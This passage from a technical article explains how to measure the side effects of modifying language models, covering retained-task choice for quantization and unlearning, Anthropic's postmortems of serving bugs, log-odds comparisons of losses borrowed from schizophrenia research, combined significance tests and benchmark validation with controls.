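The number of tasks an experimenter needs depends on the decision. Someone with 50 quantized versions of a model can use one or two tasks to discard the worst. Before releasing one of the others, a developer should test each important ability separately, unless scores on other tasks predict it with an error smaller than the loss worth finding.

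The line may also fail when a developer repairs a quantized model by training it further. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the choice of training data barely changed a 2-bit model's average on seven question-answering tasks but did change its scores on individual tasks. The line is even less suitable for unlearning and editing, which are meant to lower some scores but not others.

### Side effects near a target

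*RippleBench* (2025) measures how far the effects of unlearning spread, using questions at increasing distances from the unlearned topic. An unmodified Llama 3 model did well at every distance. After unlearning, accuracy dropped sharply on questions near the topic, and with almost every method it recovered on more distant ones. An experimenter who used only distant questions as the retained task would have seen little of this damage.

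Some near questions test knowledge that the model should have forgotten, so the experimenter should decide which ones belong to the target task and which to the retained task before seeing any scores. In *RippleBench*, accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP biology questions than on their closest neighbours, even when those neighbours covered the same topic in different words. This is a failure if the developer wants to remove the whole topic, but a small loss on neighbouring questions is desirable if the developer wants to preserve general biology.

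Editing raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer about who is president of a country. MMLU might not contain any questions about that country, so the score would stay the same even if the model now gave the new president's name for every office there. Useful near tasks would include questions about the previous president, the prime minister, and the presidents of neighbouring countries. Related questions whose answers should change, such as who commands the country's armed forces, belong to the target task.

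Tests of steering and other changes to a model's activations should include some retained tasks that require writing, because a forced choice among four letters can't show that a model has stopped writing answers. The model with suppressed cybersecurity directions, for example, kept most of its MMLU score but left most written prompts on cybersecurity unanswered. The choice of retained task can also change which method seems less damaging, as it did when Farrell and colleagues compared steering with RMU.

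### When users notice the damage first

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had a similar problem in its own testing. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

- Some requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first and 16% in the worst hour.
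- A wrong setting sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in computer code.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the processor, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

These faults were accidental, but they changed the running computation as a deliberate modification would. Anthropic says that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

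By a rough calculation, an ordinary benchmark would have needed about 300,000 questions to detect the first fault reliably. This assumes that the fault lowered accuracy by 20 points on the 0.8% of requests it affected, which would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points, and that 10% of answers flipped between right and wrong. In the worst hour, overall accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, and fewer than 800 questions would have been enough. A test on a server that received only correctly routed requests would not have detected the fault, however many questions it had.

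Testing for a specific symptom can take much less work than comparing accuracy. For example, Thai characters in an English answer are almost always an error, so a program can search for them. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and said it would also run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes further cases, from spring 2026, involving the company's programming tool. In one, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy this one was, so chance could explain part of the drop.

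Another change needed a test designed around its mechanism. To make idle sessions quicker and cheaper for users to resume, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's earlier reasoning when a session resumed after more than an hour idle. The deletion was meant to happen once, but a bug made the software repeat it at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark whose tasks run without a break would never trigger this bug. An experimenter who asked what the change could break would have tried leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then continuing it.

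### Choosing the set

A defensible choice of retained tasks starts with the damage that the modification is likely to do. Before running any test, the experimenter lists the possible kinds of damage and chooses a task for each, making sure that the unmodified model scores well above chance on it. For example:

| Modification | Damage to expect | Retained task |
|---|---|---|
| **4-bit quantization** | Errors that build up over long inputs | Finding facts in texts of 64,000 tokens or more |
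| **4-bit quantization** | Errors that build up over many steps | Maths problems with long solutions |
| **Unlearning dangerous biology** | Loss of neighbouring knowledge | Questions on general biology and medicine |
| **Unlearning dangerous biology** | Empty or confused replies on the topic | Written answers about vaccines |
| **Editing a fact** | Changes to related facts | Questions about other people and offices |
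| **Steering the tone** | Less accurate or less fluent text | Factual questions with written answers |
| **Instruction tuning** | Forgotten facts about culture, as Harmon and colleagues found | General-knowledge questions |

The experimenter then adds a broad set of tasks to detect damage that no one foresaw. These tasks should vary in subject, answer format, input length and language, because twenty multiple-choice exams in English would probably all miss the same problems. For a commercial product, the set should also include real user requests, run on the system that will serve users.

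Testing a broad set of tasks leaves fewer questions for measuring the expected damage. If 10% of answers flip, 2,000 questions on one task can reliably detect a fall of 2 points, but the same questions divided among ten tasks can detect only a fall of about 6 points on each. It therefore makes sense to use most of the questions on the damage that seems most likely, and small samples to check for large falls elsewhere. Each extra task also adds another chance of a false alarm, so the experimenter should retest any unexpected fall in the broad set with new questions before treating it as real.

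## Can losses on different tasks be compared?

Researchers often want to claim that a modification hurt one skill more than another, but a larger fall in accuracy isn't enough to support this. In the previous section's invented example, quantization lowered a model's accuracy by 2.4 points on 5-step maths problems and by 13.5 points on 50-step ones, although it did the same damage to every step. Someone who saw only the two accuracy figures might wrongly report that quantization had mainly harmed long reasoning.

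### How a general loss can look specific

Psychologists met this problem in research on schizophrenia. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, explain that people with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every kind of task. Researchers therefore looked for differential deficits, meaning tasks on which the gap was unusually large, but their findings contradicted one another. In *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit* (1973), Chapman and Chapman had argued that many of these findings came from differences between the tests. Their argument has three steps:

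1. The patients have a general deficit, which lowers their scores on nearly all tests.
2. Tests differ in discriminating power, which is how far apart they place people of different ability. It tends to be high when a test is reliable and its scores vary widely, which usually requires questions of middling difficulty.
3. The general deficit therefore produces a larger gap on the test with more discriminating power, whichever skill that test measures.

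Several dozen studies of differential deficits were appearing each year, and Chapman and Chapman judged that this artifact made the findings of most of them unclear.

The same thing can happen to a language model. Item response theory, the approach from educational testing mentioned in the fourth section, describes the chance *p* of solving a question by its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the simplest version, the log-odds equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. A modification that lowers general ability by 0.5 then lowers the log-odds on every question by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.61. For written answers, where guessing doesn't help, the effect on accuracy is:

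| Before | After | Fall (points) | Right answers kept | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 92.0% | 3.0 | 97% | 60% |
| **80%** | 70.8% | 9.2 | 89% | 46% |
| **50%** | 37.8% | 12.2 | 76% | 24% |
| **20%** | 13.2% | 6.8 | 66% | 9% |

The loss of ability is the same in every row, but accuracy falls four times as far from 50% as from 95%. Using relative changes doesn't solve the problem, because the hardest task looks worst affected when we compare the share of right answers kept, while the easiest looks worst when we compare the percentage increase in wrong answers.

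Comparing the falls in log-odds removes much of this distortion. In the example of 5-step and 50-step problems, the falls of 2.4 and 13.5 points become 0.42 and 0.55. Some real differences remain. When Li and colleagues quantized three models to 4 bits with AWQ, the log-odds fell between 2.6 and 5.5 times as far on MATH as on GSM8K, so different baselines don't seem to explain why accuracy fell more on MATH. However, the ratio of 5.5 depends on a GSM8K fall of only half a point.

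The conversion is exact only if all the questions on a task are equally hard for the model. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of solving half the questions and a 5% chance of solving the rest. It scores 50%, but a fall of 0.5 in log-odds on every question lowers its score by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.2 points on a test where it has an even chance on every question. The same loss in log-odds can therefore lower the score five times as much on one task as on another with the same baseline accuracy.

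### Matching the tasks

Chapman and Chapman recommended comparing only tasks matched on reliability, the shape of their score distribution, and the average, spread and shape of the distribution of question difficulty. They advised measuring these properties only in normal subjects. If researchers included the patients, a real specific deficit would make one task seem harder, and the matching would partly remove that deficit from the results.

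For language models, the unmodified model can take the place of the normal subjects. An experimenter could run it ten times with some randomness and pair each history question it solves in seven runs with a chemistry question it solves in seven. The baseline scores should come from fresh runs, as with the known-item filter in the third section. If the modified model then loses more on chemistry than on history, question difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

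Knight and Silverstein (2001), in *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, object that matching inevitably confounds the mental processes that the tests are meant to measure. For example, an experimenter might make a maths test as easy as a trivia test by keeping only the problems with two or three steps, but the maths test would then no longer measure long reasoning. Knight and Silverstein also cite evidence that a change in reliability can either widen or narrow the gap between groups, which challenges the premise that the more reliable test shows the larger gap.

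Discriminating power is also hard to measure. In 1978 Chapman and Chapman proposed measuring it by true score variance, the part of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) tested this index on simulated tests. The index explained only about 10% of the variance in replicable ability scores, and it worked better for some combinations of difficulty, reliability and test length than for others.

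Strauss (2001) argues in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits* that researchers can match tests without losing sight of what the tests measure. He adds that matching often remains necessary, because without it researchers may mistake a difference in sensitivity for a specific deficit. Some researchers still match tests. *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks* describes a pilot study to calibrate its tests before comparing patients, and says that matched measures are challenging to design.

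Both objections are reasonable, and someone testing a language model can often address both by reporting results for the full tasks and for matched subsets. If the model loses more on chemistry in both comparisons, neither objection explains the result. If the difference disappears after matching, the experimenter should check whether the matched questions still test the intended skill before concluding that the loss was general.

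Matching on difficulty doesn't rule out every other explanation. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, point out that one group may be less familiar with the material or the task, and that an apparent difference in one ability may come from a difference in a broader or narrower one. In a language model, a lower chemistry score could come from trouble reading or writing formulas and subscripts, and that trouble would affect any text that contains them.

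An alternative to matching is to vary one property within a single task. *Windows to the soul*, a paper on vision research in schizophrenia, recommends psychometric functions, which plot performance against a property of the stimulus, such as its contrast. An experimenter could plot a model's accuracy against the number of digits in an addition problem. If the modification weakened the model's arithmetic, accuracy should fall mainly on long sums. If the modified model also fails one in five single-digit sums, it may be having trouble with the answer format.

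Matching is also unnecessary when the artifact would work against the result. In *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, people with schizophrenia had a specific deficit on a test of responding to a letter according to the cue before it, but did relatively well on the ink-colour task from the first section. On the most important trials, the ink-colour task had more than five times the true score variance of the cue test (15.76 against 2.74), so a general deficit should have been more visible on the ink-colour task than on the cue test.

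The same reasoning applies to a model whose score falls from 95% to 85% on one task and from 50% to 45% on another. These are falls of 1.2 and 0.2 in log-odds. If the questions within each task are similarly difficult, a general loss would have lowered the 50% score by more points than the 95% score.

A claim about damage to a single skill doesn't require matched tasks. Green, Horan and Sugar (2012), in *Has the Generalized Deficit Become the Generalized Criticism?*, complain that critics raise the generalized deficit problem even where it doesn't apply. A developer who reports only that quantization lowered a model's MATH score by 4 points isn't comparing two skills, so they don't need a second, matched task.

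### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, face a similar difficulty when a patient fails one task and performs another normally. They call this pattern a dissociation and may infer that the tasks depend on different mental systems. A mild general impairment could also produce the pattern if the failed task is harder, by lowering performance on that task and leaving the easier one almost unchanged.

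Reading aloud provides better evidence. Bub and Masson (2000), in *Fundamentals of Cognitive Psychology*, point out that a reader needs a stored pronunciation for the whole word "pint", because the usual spelling rule would make it rhyme with "hint". An invented word such as "rint" has no stored pronunciation, so the reader has to work one out from the spelling. Some patients can read invented words but mispronounce words like "pint", and others have the reverse problem. Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, called a double dissociation, because "pint" would have to be both harder and easier than "rint".

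An interpretability researcher can look for the same pattern by comparing two ablations. In this invented example, a model has to complete sentences with the right name and solve sums:

| | Names | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified model** | 98% | 60% |
| **Ablation A** | 96% | 40% |
| **Ablation B** | 70% | 55% |

Ablation A lowers the score by 20 points on the sums and 2 on the names, but in log-odds the falls are 0.8 and 0.7, about what a general loss would produce. These results alone therefore don't show that A targets arithmetic. Ablation B, however, leaves the model worse at names than A does, but better at sums. This couldn't happen if both tasks depended on a single ability and more ability always meant a higher score, because the more damaging ablation would then give the lower score on both.

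The researcher has to test the difference between A and B on each task, and the two differences must go in opposite directions. It isn't enough for A to lower the score on sums and B to lower the score on names. If A also scores below B on names, A could just be the more damaging ablation.

Even a reliable double dissociation shows only that the two tasks depend on more than one thing. They may still share most of the model's components, and the difference between them may be trivial. If the names task uses lettered options and the sums need written answers, ablation B could have damaged the model's ability to choose a letter rather than its knowledge of names. Using the same answer format for both tasks rules this out. Someone who ablates hundreds of attention heads will also find some opposite patterns by chance, so a pair chosen for its contrast needs a second test on new questions.

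### Three ways to express a loss

To compare losses on tasks with different baselines or numbers of options, researchers use three simple measures. The raw difference is the fall in points. The percentage retained is the accuracy after the modification divided by the accuracy before it. Chance-corrected retention subtracts the chance level from both:

(accuracy after − 1/*k*) / (accuracy before − 1/*k*)

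The measures can give three different answers. Suppose that a modified model takes two tests with four options per question:

| | Geography | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy before** | 30% | 80% |
| **Accuracy after** | 27.5% | 73.3% |
| **Raw difference** | 2.5 points | 6.7 points |
| **Percentage retained** | 92% | 92% |
| **Chance-corrected retention** | 50% | 88% |

The model lost more points on grammar than on geography and kept the same percentage of its original score on both tests, but it lost a much larger share of its above-chance score on geography.

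The raw difference is the right measure for deciding whether to release a compressed model, because it shows how many more mistakes users will see. Researchers who study forgetting usually want to know how much of the model's ability survived, which chance-corrected retention estimates. The percentage retained has no clear meaning on a multiple-choice test, because it counts lucky guesses as retained ability. A model that had lost all its knowledge of geography would still retain 83% of its original score (25/30). For written answers, the chance level is about zero, so the percentage retained and chance-corrected retention are nearly equal.

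Chance-corrected retention doesn't correct for differences in discriminating power between tasks. In the table of log-odds, the same general loss left 97% of the ability on the easiest task and 66% on the hardest, even though the chance level was zero. Zhou and colleagues used chance-corrected retention to compare kinds of task and found that commonsense tasks lost the least under 3-bit quantization. Unless the tasks had similar baselines, part of that difference could be because the commonsense questions were easier.

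### Why ratios become unstable

The 50% for geography is also much less certain than the 88% for grammar. If both tests have 500 questions and 10% of the answers flip, the sampling error is about 1.4 points on each test. Calculating retention divides this error by the original margin above chance, which is 5 points for geography and 55 for grammar. The standard error of retention is therefore about 28 percentage points for geography but only 2.5 for grammar. The model may have kept all or none of its geography knowledge, while the 95% interval for grammar is about 83% to 93%.

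This is another reason to avoid baselines near chance, besides the floor argument in the second section. Psychologists have had similar trouble with derived scores. *Problems with individual difference measures based on some componential cognitive paradigms* (1989) examined several standard tests and found that the direct measures were highly reliable, but that ratios can be just as unreliable as differences.

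One unstable ratio can also distort an average. Suppose a model retains 88%, 90% and 92% of its margin over chance on three tests where it started at 80%, and its score on a fourth falls from 30% to 22.5%. If chance is 25% on all four tests, its retention on the fourth is −50% and its average retention is 55%. Adding up the margins before dividing gives 86%, because the fourth test contributes only 5 of the 170 points in the denominator. An experimenter who wants every task to count equally has to exclude tasks with baselines near chance.

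Interpretability researchers use a ratio of the same form. A circuit is a part of a model, made up of components and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test this, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

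Here *m* is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the right answer to an altered version of the question. *C* is the circuit, *N* is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the network's performance and 1 if it produces the same logit difference as the whole network. The fully ablated network sets the zero point, as the chance level does in chance-corrected retention.

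Two invented cases show what happens when the network barely beats that reference point:

| | *m*(*N*) | *m*(∅) | *m*(*C*) | Faithfulness | If *m*(*C*) is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong task** | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| **Weak task** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

GPT-2 Small solved none of the addition problems in MIB and 10% of the subtraction problems, so a faithfulness ratio for its arithmetic would probably be unstable. Some researchers instead use the difference between the circuit's score and the network's. This avoids the division, but a gap of 0.5 is minor when the whole network scores 5 and large when it scores 1. Mueller and colleagues chose the ratio because its values of 0 and 1 have fixed meanings.

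They calculate faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, so that the choice of size doesn't affect the comparison between methods. Using ten sizes doesn't make the results on a weak task more reliable, because all ten ratios have the same denominator and any error in it affects them all.

Two measures then summarize the ten values. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a circuit that outperforms the whole network raises the score. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so outperforming the network makes the score worse. The ratio is suited to finding components that help with a task, and the distance to explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

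### Combining tasks into one verdict

Sometimes the experimenter only needs to know whether a modification did any damage across a set of tasks. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for this, introduced in the fourth section. Each uses the losses *b* and gains *c* on every task to calculate how likely the results would be if the modification had not lowered accuracy on any task.

Pooling adds up the losses and gains over all tasks and applies the one-sided McNemar test to the totals. Every question has the same weight, so tasks with more questions have more influence on the result. For example, MMLU-Pro supplied nearly half of the group's questions for the 8B model.

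The max drop test calculates a standardized drop for each task,

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and takes the largest. The largest of several values will often be high by chance, so the test simulates fair coin tosses for every task many times and counts how often the largest simulated drop is at least as large as the real one.

Fisher's method calculates a separate p-value for each of the *T* tasks and combines them into

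−2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*(*T*))

If the modification did no harm, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom. A task adds a lot to the sum if its p-value is very small and almost nothing if its p-value is near 1.

Five invented tasks with 100 flips each show what each test is good at. On an unaffected task, 50 of the flips are losses and 50 are gains. The entries are p-values:

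| Pattern of damage | Pooling | Max drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five tasks slightly worse (57 losses, 43 gains each)** | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| **One task much worse (66 losses, 34 gains), four unaffected** | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| **One much worse, one improved by as much, three unaffected** | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.06 |

Pooling does best in the first row and the max drop test does best in the second, as in the group's simulations. Fisher's method does fairly well in both. In the last row, pooling misses the damage completely because the gains on one task cancel the losses on another.

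The group's results include both patterns. For a 4-bit version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, pooling gave a p-value of 0.000013 and the max drop test gave 0.008, which suggests that the damage was spread over several benchmarks. For the pruned Llama-3.1 8B, Fisher's method gave a far smaller p-value (about 10⁻³⁵) than pooling (10⁻¹⁹), probably because the pruned model did much worse on MATH and MMLU-Pro but better on IFEval, and pooling subtracts that improvement from the losses. Both methods clearly detected the damage in this case, but if the damage were milder, the choice of test could determine whether it was detected.

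The max drop test and Fisher's method also depend on how the experimenter divides the questions into tasks. If five tasks have equal numbers of flips, the worst one needs a p-value of about 0.01 for the max drop test to be significant at the 5% level. With 50 tasks, it needs about 0.001. An experimenter could therefore get a different result by treating the subjects of MMLU-Pro as separate tasks. Pooling gives the same result however the questions are grouped. For the other two tests, the experimenter should fix the grouping before seeing the scores.

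### What each comparison can show

None of these combined tests shows that one skill suffered more than another. Each claim needs its own comparison:

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| **The model got worse at X** | Paired test on X |
| **The model got worse at something** | Pooling, max drop test or Fisher's method |
| **X lost more right answers than Y** | Test of the difference between the two falls |
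| **X lost a larger share of ability than Y** | Chance-corrected retention with confidence intervals, and both baselines well above chance |
| **The loss on X is more than a general loss would cause** | Tasks matched on question difficulty, or a larger loss on the less sensitive task |
| **X and Y depend on partly different things** | Two modifications with opposite patterns of damage |

A common mistake is to find a significant fall on X and no significant fall on Y, and to conclude that the modification hurt X more. Suppose that each task has 1,000 questions, 10% of the answers flip, and accuracy falls by 2.5 points on X and 1.5 on Y. Each fall has a standard error of 1 point, so the two-sided p-values are about 0.01 for X and 0.13 for Y. But the claim is about the difference between the falls, which is 1 point. Its standard error is

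√(*f*(X)/*N*(X) + *f*(Y)/*N*(Y)) = 1.4 points

A difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. The errors of both tasks add up, so detecting a difference between two falls takes twice as many questions per task as detecting a single fall of the same size.

For log-odds or retained shares, resampling is easier than using a formula. The experimenter draws questions from each task at random with replacement, keeping both models' marks for each question together, and recalculates the difference between the tasks. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of plausible differences. If a baseline is too close to chance, the recalculated ratios will vary widely from one draw to the next, and the experimenter can report the raw difference instead.

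## How is a task checked before it is used?

An experimenter can check a task by trying it on changes to a model whose effects are already known. If the score drops when the model hasn't changed, or stays the same when the model has clearly got worse, the task is a poor guide to a modification whose effect is unknown.

### Choosing tasks by watching models learn

A model that has seen more text should usually be more capable, so training is one change whose effect has a known direction. In 2024, two companies used training to sort benchmarks.

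Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes a search for tasks that could compare sets of training data in nine languages, including Thai, Swahili and Telugu. The team collected 185 tasks and trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, using 30 billion tokens of text for each. They tested the models at regular intervals and judged each task by four criteria:

| Criterion | Measure | Threshold |
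|---|---|---|
| **Steady improvement** | Spearman correlation between training step and score | 0.5 on average |
| **Low noise** | Average final score / standard deviation between training runs | Above 20 |
| **Above chance** | Best model's score − chance level | 3 standard deviations |
| **Consistent ordering** | Kendall's tau between the rankings at one test and the next | None |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same *n* things. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is

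1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose a model scores 30, 33, 32, 36 and 38 at five points in its training. Only the second and third scores are out of order, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation between score and training order is 0.9.

To measure noise, the team trained four more models that differed only in their random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training text. They calculated the standard deviation of the scores at each step and averaged it over training. They exempted tasks with written answers from the noise threshold, partly because some multilingual models score well on other tasks but reply in the wrong language when they have to write.

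The threshold for scores above chance comes from Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a later guide that restates the method. It is needed in addition to the noise threshold because a task can pass the noise threshold with scores close to chance. For example, a yes-or-no test with a mean score of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points has a ratio of mean to standard deviation of 26, which easily passes the noise threshold, but its mean is only one standard deviation above the 50% expected by chance.

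About half of the tasks failed, and the other 96 became a collection called FineTasks. A task could work in one language and fail in another, even when the same method produced both translations. XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was reliable in six languages but not in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese versions, and only the one that native speakers wrote was reliable.

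Databricks tested 39 benchmarks on five models with 3 billion parameters each, trained on 20 to 500 tokens per parameter. It expected a good benchmark to give higher scores to models trained on more text. Some benchmarks did this regardless of how many worked examples the prompt contained, but others did it only with certain numbers of examples. On StrategyQA, scores rose with more training when the prompt had no examples but fell when it had one.

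Databricks removed a group of benchmarks on which scores did not rise steadily, and sometimes fell, as training increased. It suspected that these had disputed answers, near-identical questions, or one answer that was right too often. It kept another group, including MMLU, on which the 3-billion-parameter models did no better than guessing, because it wanted to build models that could do those tasks. That makes sense for a company that expects its models to improve, but someone who plans to quantize one of these models should leave such tasks out.

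A benchmark that ranked five models at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order right. If Databricks had tried five different numbers of examples, the chance of at least one correct order would still be only about 4%. A larger worry is that the check assumes more training improves whatever a benchmark measures, as the company acknowledges. A sound test of a skill that doesn't improve with training would therefore look like a bad test.

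### How signal and noise predict good decisions

Heineman and colleagues developed this approach further with 30 benchmarks and at least 375 models (their paper also says 465). They judge each benchmark by its ratio of signal to noise, introduced in the first section. For example, if 25 models score between 30 and 42 with an average of 36, the signal is 12/36, or 0.33. If one model's score varies around 36 with a standard deviation of 0.9 near the end of training, the noise is 0.9/36, or 0.025, and the ratio is about 13.

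One test of whether a high signal-to-noise ratio leads to better choices of training data used models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different datasets, which gave 300 pairs of datasets to compare. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs whose scores fall in the same order for the small models as for the largest ones. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

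Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark also helped. Using only the 16 of 57 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. Using only six topics from AutoBencher, a benchmark generated by a language model, raised it by 5%. Heineman and colleagues also report that choosing MMLU subjects this way reduced the error by 32% when they used small models to predict a larger model's score.

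They suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven subjects on average, and of at least 10 about 8% of the time.

The choice of score made a bigger difference than the choice of subjects. On Minerva MATH, a set of maths problems, ranking small models by exact answers gave a decision accuracy of 51%, which is about chance. Ranking them by the probability they gave to the text of the right answer, adjusted for length, raised this to 90%. This probability score could mislead when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model may solve a problem in different words and give the benchmark's wording a low probability.

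### Why a good learning curve isn't enough

Scores that rise smoothly during training may not fall smoothly when someone modifies the finished model. A maths score may rise because the model is learning algebra, English and the answer format together, whereas an ablation may remove only one of these. The model also becomes confident in more of its answers as scores rise, so a mild modification may change very few of them.

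These studies also measure noise as the difference in scores between training runs, or between copies from one run. That is the wrong kind of noise for a before-and-after comparison, because a quantized model and its original come from the same copy. Suppose scores on a test of 3,000 questions average 45% and vary by 3 points between training runs. The ratio of the average to the variation is 15, so Hugging Face would probably have rejected the test. But if quantization flips 5% of the answers, the standard error of the paired comparison is 0.4 points, and the test can reliably detect a fall of 1.1 points.

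Newer methods of rating benchmarks leave the same gap. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains, and how many capable models report a score. GSM8K ranked 140th, yet a small Qwen model's score on it fell by 7 points when Li and colleagues quantized the model to 4 bits, so the test is still useful for that comparison. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first, but it is so hard that a small model would probably score too low before quantization for a drop to show.

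### Negative and positive controls

A more direct check is to change the actual model in ways whose effects are known. A negative control is a change that should do no harm, such as running the same model a second time or on a different type of processor. Some answers will change, as they did when Kübler and colleagues made such changes, but about as many should become right as become wrong. If the score falls significantly, the problem is in the set-up or the statistics.

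The negative control has to go through every step of the experiment, including any filtering of questions. It also has to be repeated, because a faulty procedure that raises a false alarm 30% of the time would pass a single control 70% of the time but five in a row only 17% of the time.

A positive control is a change that should damage the ability the task is supposed to measure. For a test of biology knowledge, the ideal control is a matching model that never learned the biology, like the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. Few experimenters can afford to train one. A smaller model from the same family is a cheaper substitute, but it will also be worse at most other things. For a test of compressed models, the control can be much heavier compression, which is usually easy to arrange.

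The severity of the control also matters. Heavy compression can leave a model unable to write a readable answer, and its score on almost any task will then collapse. A control this severe shows that the score can fall, but not that the task would reveal a loss of a few points, which is what most experimenters are looking for.

### Do scores fall further as damage increases?

Graded damage checks a task by applying the same harmful change to a model at several strengths. More severe versions should lower the score more, apart from small reversals due to noise. The results also show roughly how mild a change the task can reveal.

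Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, provide the data for such a check, although they set out to study quantization rather than the tasks. They compressed eight models to between 2 and 6 bits and compared them with 8-bit versions, because they lacked the computing power to run the full-precision originals. They used 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and 800 from CRUXEval, in which a model works out what a short Python program does. They also used MuSR, which asks multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 1,000 words. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) at 8 bits and then at 2 bits:

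| Model | MMLU-Pro | CRUXEval | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2B** | 14.8 → 11.9 | 25.2 → 22.7 | 40.6 → 37.5 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 45.0 → 39.5 | 37.3 → 38.0 | 43.2 → 42.0 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 49.9 → 42.9 | 54.2 → 43.3 | 44.8 → 42.5 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 38.3 → 17.8 | 31.6 → 25.7 | 37.1 → 40.0 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 55.3 → 38.8 | 55.4 → 46.2 | 43.5 → 41.1 |
| **Phi-3 mini** | 27.5 → 6.1 | 6.6 → 0.4 | 7.7 → 7.7 |
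| **Phi-3 medium** | 47.1 → 3.2 | 26.7 → 0.6 | 25.8 → 0.3 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 31.4 → 24.1 | 12.5 → 19.6 | 41.1 → 40.6 |

An experimenter first has to confirm that reducing the number of bits damaged the models progressively more. The evidence here is that perplexity on Wikipedia text never improved for any model as the number of bits went down.

MMLU-Pro passes the check fairly well. All eight models scored lower at 2 bits than at 8. At the levels in between, models sometimes scored higher with fewer bits, but mostly by less than 2 points. If 20% of answers change between right and wrong, which is plausible when models write out their reasoning, 1,400 questions are enough to reliably detect a drop of about 3 points. For Gemma 2 9B, the test can therefore detect the 5.5-point drop at 2 bits, but the 1.1-point drop at 3 bits is too small to distinguish from chance.

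On MuSR, only Phi-3 medium's score fell by more than about 3 points, and that model had broken down, with a perplexity of 57 instead of 4.6. Llama 3 8B lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score, yet its MuSR score went up. The most likely reason is that most of the models scored less than 10 points above chance on MuSR, so their scores had little room to fall. Guessing should score roughly 35%, because the murder mysteries have two suspects and the other questions have only a few options. The two Phi-3 models scored well below that even at 8 bits. Their MuSR prompt had no worked example, so they probably had trouble with the answer format.

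Davidsson and Nugues argue that quantization affects knowledge and reasoning more than understanding of text, and they describe Llama 3 70B's text comprehension as quite resilient. Its MuSR score fell by only 2.4 points, but it started only about 8 points above chance. The model lost about 28% of its margin above chance on MuSR, compared with 36% on MMLU-Pro. Because the MuSR margin is so small, sampling error alone could account for the difference between these percentages.

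CRUXEval is a good test of quantization for some models but not for others. Llama 3 70B scored 55.4% with 8-bit weights, 51.7% with 4-bit weights and 46.2% with 2-bit weights, and a good task should show this kind of decline. Mistral's score rose from 12.5% to 19.6% as its weights became less precise. The much smaller Gemma 2B scored about 25%, so Mistral may have been losing marks for the format of its answers, and heavy quantization may have changed that format. Anyone who wants to use CRUXEval on Mistral should read some of its answers first.

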